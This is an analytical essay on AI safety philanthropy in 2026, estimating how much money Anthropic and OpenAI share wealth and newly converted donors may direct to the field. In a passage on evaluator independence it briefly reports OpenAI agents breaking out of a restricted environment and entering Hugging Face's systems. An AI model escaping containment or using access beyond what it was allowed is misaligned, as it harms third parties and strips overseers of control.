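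Alexander Berger of Coefficient later spoke of roughly $40 billion a year. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, this is essentially Ransohoff's estimate, so the two figures shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

The 10 per cent payout looks too high for the OpenAI Foundation, which owns most of this wealth. In a later model, its stake is worth $221.5 billion, so a 10 per cent payout would be about $22 billion a year. The Foundation's goal for its first year of large-scale giving was $1 billion. If it paid out 1 per cent a year and everyone else paid out 10 per cent, Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to about $17 billion.

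That later model, from the July EA Forum post *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), tries to estimate how much would go to AI safety alone. It starts with the value of the shares, then estimates how much the owners can sell, how much they will pay out each year, what portion will go to "strict AI safety" and, finally, how much the field could use well. PierreChuzeville calls it a scenario model, not a forecast, and asks readers to challenge the assumptions.

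In the main scenario, new funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. It rises because the scenario assumes that Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can sell far more of their shares from 2028. The founders then provide $3.68 billion a year and the Foundation $3.17 billion, although the Foundation's stake is nearly three times as large.

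In the model, the founders therefore give 4.7 per cent of their pledged wealth to AI safety every year, compared with 1.4 per cent for the Foundation. If the founders paid out 10 per cent a year, as Ransohoff assumed, almost half of their giving would have to go to AI safety to reach that figure, which is about the proportion Coefficient planned for 2026. The founders may give that share, but they have not publicly committed to it.

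PierreChuzeville describes the 2028 figure of $6.84 billion as 31 times the 2025 level, but this depends on a baseline of only $0.22 billion for 2025. Coefficient alone reported $351 million that year, and Manifund's table adds up to about $570 million. The baseline may be lower partly because it uses a stricter definition of AI safety. The 2028 figure would be less than four times Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026.

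The low baseline also makes the field look less able to use the money. In the model, AI safety groups can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and about $20 billion piles up by the end of 2032. Coefficient alone expected to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026. Its commitments cover several years and may include work that the model leaves out, but the limit still looks too low for 2028. It is reasonable to worry that money will arrive faster than the field can use it, since Coefficient was already short of grantmaking staff before any of this money arrived.

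The $6.84 billion excludes Anthropic's ordinary employees, even though they can sell their shares before the founders can. PierreChuzeville puts the employees' charitable pool at $10.9 billion, while Ransohoff assumed $60 billion. If they gave away 10 per cent of the pool a year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the smaller pool would provide about $220 million a year and the larger one $1.2 billion. Either amount would be a large addition to the model's $0.41 billion for 2027.

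### Which assumptions matter most

A simpler calculation shows where most of the uncertainty comes from. Take Ransohoff's $370 billion and 10 per cent payout, and suppose that a fifth of the giving goes to AI safety. The result is $7.4 billion a year, close to PierreChuzeville's figure. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Low value | AI safety giving per year | High value | AI safety giving per year |
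|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payout | 1% | $0.7 billion | 10% | $7.4 billion |
| Portion for AI safety | 5% | $1.9 billion | 50% | $18.5 billion |
| Share prices | half | $3.7 billion | double | $14.8 billion |
| Promised money that donors really give | half | $3.7 billion | all | $7.4 billion |

The payout rate and the portion for AI safety matter most, because each could plausibly vary tenfold. The low payout rate is still above what the OpenAI Foundation planned for its first year. A portion of 50 per cent is about what Coefficient planned in 2026, and 5 per cent is near a rough guess for the OpenAI Foundation, if AI model safety gets a quarter of Manifund's estimate for it.

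The founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion in February 2026. By October it was worth $79 billion at the price in the latest private funding round, and in November it was worth $112 billion at the offer price in the stock market listing. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, which took about $19 billion off the pledge. They closed at $87.64 on 23 November, but by 4 December, according to Fortune, they were about 45 per cent above the offer price. The pledge was then worth over $160 billion.

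These swings are very large compared with what AI safety groups receive now. But the tripling of the pledge in nine months matters less than whether the donors give 5 or 50 per cent of the money to AI safety, and nobody outside Anthropic has good evidence on that.

The founders may not give everything they promised. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, said that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. If transformative AI arrived during a delay of several years, the effect on AI safety would be much the same as if the founders had broken their promise.

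AI safety would get less than $50 million a year if every assumption in the table took its low value, and $37 billion a year if every one took its high value. Neither extreme is likely, but the assumptions may well move together. Rapid progress in AI would tend to raise share prices and lead donors to give sooner and put more into safety, while a slump could have the opposite effects. The middle of the range is therefore less certain than if the assumptions varied independently.

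### When the money can move

Hardly any of the money from the listing could have become grants in 2026, because trading began on 19 November and most holders' shares are locked up for up to 180 days, into May 2027. The lock-up could end somewhat sooner, after Anthropic reports first-quarter results. According to the Associated Press, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders must wait up to 365 days for some of their shares, though others may be released at around 180 days. The model's jump in 2028 is consistent with these delays.

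Some staff could sell much sooner. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported, citing the prospectus, that up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders were free to trade on the first day. They were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Another 303 million shares were due for release on 15 December and about a billion more by early February, though outside investors own some of these.

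If staff had given even 1 per cent of that $26 billion to AI safety before the end of December, the total would have been about $260 million, as much as Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation in the whole year. But donors who rush to give in December for tax reasons would probably use donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement, so researchers might not receive the money until 2027 or later.

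In February 2026, before the listing, Anthropic also arranged a tender offer in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find staff who wanted to sell, so the sellers may have raised less than $6 billion.

Nobody has published how much of this money went to charity. If 5 per cent of $6 billion had gone to AI safety, it would have received $300 million, more than half of Manifund's total for 2025. An amount that large would be hard to miss if it had gone directly to research groups, but it could be in donor-advised funds or part of the money Longview moves for its clients. It is less likely to be at Astralis, which Transformer expected to benefit from Anthropic employees' donations but which refuses them, according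 to Manifund.

The employee gifts that are easy to find are political. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. These gifts count as election spending, and American law requires campaigns to report them, but a donation from the same person to a research group could easily have stayed private.

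The expected money changed how other donors gave in 2026. Good Ventures sped up its grants partly because it thought many more donors would soon arrive, and some individuals reasoned the same way. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, argued that his donations would do more good before the new money came, and said he would probably plan his giving accordingly. Donors who agree with Kaufman will give more in 2026 and possibly less in 2027, so some of the growth in 2026 may come from donations that would otherwise have been made later.

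### Whether these donors are converts

Most of the money probably belongs to people who were interested in charity, and often in AI risk, long before they were rich. As doctoral students, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities did the most good. Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell have signed a public pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 about why he had come to identify as an effective altruist, a supporter of the movement to find the ways of giving that help most.

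People can care about effective charities without fearing advanced AI. But those who joined Anthropic in its first two years chose a company that presented safety as its purpose, before ChatGPT made AI famous. They are also likely to have the most to give, because they received shares when the company was worth far less and qualify for the 3-to-1 match. Their donations belong in the category of AI-company wealth.

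Later hires are harder to classify. Some will have worried about AI since university. Others came for the pay or the technical work and may never have thought about AI risk before joining. A few of this second group may have become worried because of what they saw at Anthropic. They would be converts in the ordinary sense, although their donations would also depend on their shares.

Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. This suggests that effective altruism is more popular at Anthropic than at other AI companies, but those who registered were well under 1 per cent of the workforce Anthropic had by November, and three of them were recruiters who may have been there to hire.

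AI's commercial success will have given people who already cared about AI safety much more money to donate. So even if billions of dollars arrive in 2027 and 2028, they won't show that Todd was right to expect new donors as AI safety became mainstream. To identify donors who became concerned more recently, someone would need to ask later hires when they began to worry about AI and whether they gave to AI safety before they had shares to sell.

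### Established donors who own Anthropic shares

Four of the established AI safety funders in Manifund's table, or the people behind them, invested in Anthropic before almost anyone expected it to be worth over a trillion dollars. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part.

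A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. That nonprofit may now hold a large and fast-growing block of Anthropic shares. If it funds AI safety grants, some of the money that appears to come from the couple's Facebook wealth actually comes from Anthropic shares.

Transformer's comparison of the founders' pledge with Moskovitz's wealth implies that he has about $10 billion. Coefficient planned to give away $2 billion in 2026, mostly his and Tuna's money, and at that rate $10 billion would last about five years. Good Ventures probably has substantial assets that the estimate excludes, and the couple have always intended to give away nearly everything. But a foundation that expected its Anthropic shares to keep rising would find it easier to spend at that pace.

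Tallinn's record gives less reason to think that AI shares increased his giving. His giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund stayed flat in 2026, while Anthropic's value rose severalfold. He may have sold his shares, or he may be waiting until he can sell them. He may also be giving more in other ways, such as through Lightcone Commons.

If these shares did pay for some of the growth in 2026, the main conclusion about converts would stay the same, since Moskovitz, Tallinn and Macroscopic's founders all worried about AI well before 2022. It would affect forecasts, though, because donations from Facebook and Skype fortunes may depend more on the AI boom than they appear to.

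### The objection about independence

Some people who want more money for AI safety are uneasy about getting it from Anthropic's shareholders. Nonprofits test AI models, investigate accidents and advise governments on rules for AI companies. If these nonprofits come to depend on donors whose wealth is in those companies' shares, they may avoid conclusions that would make the shares fall.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their restricted environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluator METR, who spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Redwood could do this partly because of its funding from Coefficient, most of whose money comes from Facebook shares. A similar investigation of Anthropic would be harder to trust if Anthropic's employees funded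 the group doing it, even if the investigators were completely honest.

Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous capabilities call for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that many of the company's employees have friends in AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

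Donors can create a bias without pressuring grantees, by choosing groups whose views they share. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and Transformer wrote that groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, were unlikely to get much. Research on making models safer would get more, since it is useful to Anthropic as well as to everyone else. This kind of bias seems more serious than pressure on grantees, because a rule against accepting certain donations doesn't help a group that nobody offers money to.

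Grantees have dealt with the conflict in different ways. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The publisher of Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, takes no personal donations from employees of leading AI developers. In March 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on such gifts.

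A group can keep a strict donation policy more easily if it has other donors. METR can refuse an Anthropic engineer's money partly because Coefficient, Tallinn and others will fund it. Established donors and new ones from outside the industry are therefore worth more to evaluators than the amount they give. A pooled fund puts someone else between the donor and the grantee, but the grantee would still depend on Anthropic shares if most of the fund's money came from them.

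Coefficient responds that somebody has to pay for this work before governments are ready to. Berger argued that philanthropy can move faster than the state, that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have had trouble keeping staff. He also said Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In July he told an audience that he didn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant as the new money arrived, and that there was plenty of room for other organisations.

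These are good reasons to prefer philanthropy to having no outside scrutiny, but they don't cover the case where most philanthropists hold shares in the companies under scrutiny. More donors would help only if some of them made their money elsewhere, or at least disagreed with Anthropic about what safety requires. If new donors mostly follow Coefficient's advice, they will add few new opinions about which grants to make.

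The Next Web raised a related objection, that money for checking AI companies will shrink when their shares fall, just as the need for checks grows. It is plausible that the money would shrink, because a fall in AI shares would hurt the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's donors and perhaps some established donors together. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell. Outside scrutiny would be more urgent if the cause was a serious accident or a struggling company becoming less careful, but it might be less urgent if investors had simply decided that AI was improving more slowly than they expected.

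If Anthropic's share price crashed, grantees would probably be safer than they were after FTX collapsed, when the bankruptcy forced some of them to return grants. Kaufman pointed out that Anthropic's employees came by their shares legitimately, so a crash wouldn't give anyone a similar claim on donations that charities had already received. A donor-advised fund that has sold its shares and holds cash is also protected from a later fall in the price. Shares that donors have promised but can't yet sell are most at risk, and in December 2026 they made up nearly all of the money.

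## Evidence from donor counts: how much of the money can be traced to new donors

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Beckers give under their own names, but many donors who use an adviser or a pooled fund do not. The available evidence on how much of Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026 comes from newly converted donors consists of a few totals in funders' letters, one charity's count of its first-time donors, and American election filings, which name people but cover a different kind of spending. This is too little information to estimate the amount, but enough to put limits on it.

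### What intermediaries disclose

Coefficient Giving discloses the most. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that it had more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million in 2025. Its total giving rose by more than 50 per cent, to over $1 billion. These donors therefore supplied about 15 per cent of the money in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. They accounted for about 30 per cent of the increase, and Good Ventures for the rest.

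The $200 million covers all of Coefficient's causes, including malaria, housing and farm animal welfare, and the letter doesn't give the AI portion. If outside donors split their money among causes in the same proportions as Coefficient overall, about 35 per cent, or $70 million, went to AI safety. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because some donors may come to Coefficient only for its work on AI and others only for housing. Coefficient advises about 20 AI safety donors, so $70 million would average about $3.5 million each, which is plausible for a service aimed at people who give at least $250,000 a year.

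Coefficient doesn't publish when its outside donors first gave to AI safety or how they became rich, so some may be established donors or early Anthropic employees. It expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten in 2025, and in October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. Coefficient clearly expects more donors, but it would need the same staff whether it was advising Anthropic's shareholders or people newly persuaded to fund AI safety.

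Some of these donors' grants may not appear in any total. Coefficient Giving usually advises donors on their own grants and doesn't pool their money, so a client's grant to a think tank may not appear in Coefficient's public lists. It could also be missing from Manifund's table.

Longview discloses less. It sends the reports on its private funds directly to donors, which it says lets it support riskier or confidential projects. It also recommends AI safety grants to people who give more than $100,000 a year, and offers each of them an introductory call to find grants that suit their industry and country. This service might well appeal as much to a busy Anthropic engineer as to an executive who became worried about AI last winter and knows nobody in the field.

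JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund describes itself as having many donors, but Manifund names none of them in its profile of the fund. The fund has no formal way to donate, and in November its website was only a placeholder. It says it has raised more than $30 million since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Manifund's forecast that it would give $40 million in 2026 alone. The fund's description may be out of date. If the fund has raised much more since then, the public record doesn't show who gave the money.

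The same donors can also account for growth at several intermediaries. Coefficient refers some of the donors it advises to Longview's funds and to Zhang's. If one new client takes Coefficient's advice and puts $5 million into a Longview fund, both organisations could report directing the money.

*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, criticises pooling for a different reason. The author argues that when an adviser combines many people's money, their separate views about what to fund are averaged together. The author also writes that "unhobbled" donors, meaning people who give quickly, take risks and publicly back causes, "have not emerged". This is some evidence against a large influx of new donors, since the author wants them and would have reason to notice them. But a cautious newcomer who gave $3 million through Longview would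 not count as "unhobbled", and the author would not see the gift.

The essay also suggests why converts might be slow to appear. Apart from people with AI fortunes, it describes the best prospects as scattered rich people who are becoming concerned, and founders in neighbouring industries. Finding and persuading them would probably take months or years, according to the essay. If so, someone alarmed by the AI news of 2025 might not make a large grant until 2027.

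### Small donors and first-time donors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, has published the kind of count that larger funders have not. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million:

| Donors to MIRI's fundraiser | Number | Share of the money | Average gift |
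|---|---|---|---|
| New | 195 | 38% | about $3,500 |
| Returning | 155 | 62% | about $7,200 |

These donors were new to MIRI but not necessarily to AI safety. Because MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, someone who started giving to other groups in 2021 could easily count as new. The count can also leave out people who came to AI safety recently, since someone who first gave to MIRI in 2023 because of ChatGPT would count as returning. MIRI treats all its anonymous donors as a single donor, so the number of people is also a little too low.

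The 195 donors MIRI counted as new were more than half of the people who gave, but they supplied about 4 per cent of the money once the large gifts that came with the fundraiser are included. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. These gifts brought the total to $16.3 million, of which Moskovitz supplied 61 per cent. The anonymous gift was about four times as large as the new donors' combined gifts, so if that donor was also new, the new donors' share would rise to 22 per cent.

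Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, had many more donors but raised less. It raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, about $690 each, and made six grants on the risks of AI and other emerging technologies. At that average, the $100 million that Astralis planned for 2026 would require about 145,000 donors. Longview is now closing the fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund also relied on public donations. It granted $5–6 million a year up to 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. This drop is very weak evidence about donors, and probably doesn't mean that their support collapsed, because the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026. Its managers said they closed it partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The same friction may explain why it made only 20 grants in 2025, down from 100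 to 200 a year.

Excluding Zhang's fund, donations through Manifund's own platform came to about $4.2 million in 2025 and $4.3 million by November 2026, a pace of a little over $5 million a year. That would be growth of perhaps a quarter, whereas Manifund expected the whole field to triple in 2026.

Even a platform open to everyone can depend on one rich donor. Anton Makiievskyi alone gave the first $1 million for grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses. That money drew 581 applications and funded 33 projects.

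Individuals gave a combined $7.6 million to MIRI's fundraiser, to the Emerging Challenges Fund and through Manifund's platform (excluding Zhang's fund). Even if all of them were converts, their donations would be less than half a per cent of the 2026 total, which is too little to explain the growth. Small donors may matter in other ways, such as by showing a politician that voters care or giving a group some independence from its largest funder.

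Surveys cannot replace a count of large donors. InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* (2026) reported that about 93 per cent of rich donors expected to maintain or increase their giving in 2026. But Foundation Source, which ran the survey, asked private foundations and people with donor-advised funds about their giving in general, so the 93 per cent would include someone who planned to keep supporting the same hospital.

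Nobody seems to have published a survey asking rich donors whether they have started giving to AI safety. Such a survey would be hard to do well, because a few dozen people could account for most of the new money, and a sample of several hundred rich donors could easily miss all of them.

### Election filings as a separate test

US election filings name some donors whom philanthropic records don't. Super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising, must disclose their donors. A rich person who had recently become alarmed about AI might well give to both campaigns and research groups, so if there were many such people, some of them should appear in the filings of committees that support AI safety rules.

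Most of these committees belong to one network centred on Public First Action, a nonprofit that runs one super PAC for each party and a third that supports both. Half of Anthropic's $40 million came in February, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported. The individual donors are more useful here, because a company's gift is not evidence of how many people were newly persuaded to give.

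Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the main donors to the bipartisan committee through September. Individuals gave it $3.9 million, including $3.15 million from Anthropic's staff. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a separate tracker, lists the same figure for Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $400,000.

Individuals gave much less directly to the two party committees, about $237,000 to the Democratic one and, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), about $161,000 to the Republican one. Dream NYC, a separate committee that backed the New York congressional candidate Alex Bores, had raised about $402,000 by the end of March, and Transformer lists an Anthropic employee as the source of $290,000 of it. Adding up the named individuals across all four committees gives these totals:

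| Employer on the filing | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.65 million | 77% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta | $0.36 million | 8% |
| Anyone else | $0.71 million | 15% |
| All named individuals | $4.71 million | 100% |

Most of the money in the third row isn't from newcomers either. Michael Cohen, who studies AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 of it. He was new to this kind of spending but already worked on the subject. He said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and was motivated in particular by Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In April, when six individuals had given to the network's committees, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* described them as including two Anthropic researchers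 and others with links to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community.

Including one much larger donor could overturn this result. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave $3.5 million in April to a committee called You Can Push Back, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. Adding his donation to the table would raise the share given by people who don't work for AI companies from 15 per cent to about half.

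Larsen is a possible but doubtful convert. The American Prospect reported that he spent the money to support Bores and described him as an investor in Anthropic. He was rich before the AI boom, so his donation may not depend on Anthropic's shares, but he had a financial interest in the industry. He may also have supported AI safety earlier, or backed Bores for reasons unrelated to it.

The Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC, looks more like a response to AI's growing prominence. It launched in June with about $5 million from technology workers, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Unions and parents' groups were not among the usual supporters of AI safety. But the alliance campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules, so its donors may care more about jobs or children than about losing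 control of AI systems. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the alliance had less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June, so either it had spent most of the $5 million within two weeks or some of that money had been pledged but not yet paid.

All these named donors gave much less than donors whose names are secret. Public First Action is a nonprofit that doesn't have to identify its donors and can pass their money to super PACs. At the end of June, it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so unnamed donors gave about $60 million.

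Some of that money went into elections. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its first gift to influence federal elections. In April, Transformer inferred from this that at least $5.5 million of the money that had reached the super PACs came from other, secret donors. By the end of September, Public First Action had passed on about $24.3 million, including $15.4 million to the Democratic committee, according to Transformer. By the same reasoning, all of it would have come from other donors, unless Anthropic's second gift came without the condition.

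Public First Action's organisers attribute the surge in June to a backlash against the industry's spending. If they are right, some of the $60 million may come from rich people who had never given to anything related to AI. It may equally come from Anthropic employees who didn't want their names in a filing. The second explanation fits the named donors better, but anonymous donors may differ from them.

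By October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the committees that support AI safety as a major funding force, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter. The political money grew quickly, and most of the identifiable donors worked at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the undisclosed growth in philanthropy has a similar source. The evidence is weak partly because Astralis, one of the fastest-growing intermediaries, doesn't accept money from these donors.

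### How large the converts' share could be

Since most donors are unknown, the most useful calculation is to assign whole funders' money to converts and see how far the total could go. These cases all use Manifund's November forecast of $1,852 million for 2026:

| Money assumed to come from converts | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Beckers's GTR fund only | $10 million | 0.5% |
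| All money through Longview, Astralis, Zhang's fund, the GTR fund and Manifund | $358 million | 19% |
| The $358 million and a fifth of Coefficient's AI money | $558 million | 30% |
| The $358 million and the OpenAI Foundation's money | $608 million | 33% |

The first row counts only publicly visible individuals who gave a large amount through a funder in Manifund's table and had no known record before ChatGPT. It assumes that Beckers is a convert, which his timing suggests but doesn't prove, and that his fund gives $10 million in 2026. It also assumes that no unnamed donor is a convert, which is almost certainly false, so the true share is probably higher than 0.5 per cent.

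For five funders, the second row is based on the opposite assumption, that all their donors are converts. But some of Longview's clients are almost certainly established donors, and others probably work at Anthropic or OpenAI. The $358 million total also includes Longview's nuclear grants and counts some of Zhang's money twice, so the real figure for these five funders must be lower.

The third row adds $200 million from Coefficient, a fifth of its billion. That proportion is from 2025, when donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's money across all causes. Applying it to AI in 2026 assumes that the proportion was the same for AI, that it didn't change and that all the outside donors were converts. It also assumes that their money is part of Coefficient's billion. Muehlhauser's description implies that it is additional, in which case the total would be $2,052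 million and the converts' share 27 per cent.

The last row counts the OpenAI Foundation as a convert, for readers who think a new funder should count as new whatever its origin. This stretches the term, because the Foundation's money is AI-company wealth. The row also uses Manifund's figure of $250 million for the Foundation, which is probably too high for AI safety alone. Adding the fifth of Coefficient's money as well would bring the share to 44 per cent, still less than half.

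Assuming that converts gave only part of the $358 million yields a less extreme estimate. Each tenth of it they gave adds about two percentage points to their share of the total. If they gave a quarter, for example, their donations came to about $90 million, or 5 per cent of the total.

The 2026 total includes donors who were already giving in 2025, so growth has to be calculated separately. The five funders in the second row moved roughly $100 million in 2025, assuming Astralis gave about $20 million and Beckers gave nothing. On that basis, their total grew by about $257 million in 2026, while the whole field's grew by about $1,266 million. Even if converts supplied all of the growth at these five funders, they would account for about a fifth of the field's increase.

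The calculation could miss converts' money in two places. One is Lightcone Commons, where about $20 million of the expected first round has no public source. Counting all of that as converts' money would raise the 19 per cent to just over 20. The other is gifts made directly to research groups, such as the anonymous $2.9 million to MIRI, which are not in Manifund's table. Raising the converts' share from 0.5 per cent to 10 per cent through direct gifts alone would take about 67 of that size. A few dozen could plausibly have stayed private, but nearly 70 is less plausible because each recipient would have staff, a board and accounts.

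### Whether new donors matter more than the bulletin allowed

The best argument that new donors are contributing starts with the intermediaries' rapid growth. Coefficient more than doubled its money from outside donors in 2025. Longview more than doubled its giving in the same year and then aimed to triple it. Astralis planned to go from roughly $20 million to $100 million. The established donors with the largest public records don't explain this growth well. Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund was flat, and Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through Coefficient, so they don't need Longview. Most of Anthropic's shareholders couldn't yet sell their shares. It is reasonable to suspect that some of the people behind the growth are new donors.

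Coefficient says outside donors can do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last dollar. If so, $90 million from converts would do as much good as $180 million to $450 million of extra spending by Good Ventures. The advantage would shrink as outside donors gave more and filled the best funding gaps.

The amounts grew quickly but are small relative to total donations. Coefficient's outside money for AI was about $70 million in 2025, assuming donors divided their money among causes as Coefficient did. If that doubled again in 2026 and all of it came from converts, it would be about 7 per cent of the 2026 total after adding it to that total. Astralis is the most promising case, but its entire growth of about $80 million is only 4 per cent of the 2026 total.

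However, nearly all the large donors who can be named are familiar. Moskovitz supplied all the growth in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and most of the new money at MIRI. The named political donors are mostly Anthropic staff. Beckers is the only clear newcomer with a large public commitment to AI safety philanthropy, and Larsen is at best a possible newcomer among political donors. If converts were giving hundreds of millions of dollars, they or their grantees would probably have announced more of the gifts by now.

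This argument depends heavily on which donors choose to be named. Moskovitz and Tallinn have publicly supported the field for years and lose little by being named again. Someone who is new to a controversial subject and doesn't want many applications has good reasons to give through Longview. Nearly all the named donors could therefore be established even if a fair number of the unnamed ones were new.

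The calculation supports only part of each argument. It leaves little doubt that most of the 2026 money, and most of the growth, did not come from new converts. But it doesn't confirm the July bulletin's remark that AI's prominence had not yet brought in "lots" of money from newly converted people, because they may have given what most people would call a lot. At 5 per cent of the total, they would have given more than any funder except Coefficient gave in 2025, and at the 19 per cent ceiling, over 60 per cent as much as the whole field gave that year.

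The share seems most likely to be in the single digits, because Longview accounts for more than half of the $358 million and probably has many clients who are either established donors or rich from AI stock. This is a guess, since the clients' names are private, and a list of Longview's ten largest clients could easily prove it wrong.

Funders could replace the guess with actual figures without naming any donors. MIRI published how many of its donors were new and how much they gave, using only its own donation records. Longview, Astralis and Coefficient could ask each large donor when they first gave to AI safety and whether their wealth comes from an AI company, and publish the totals.
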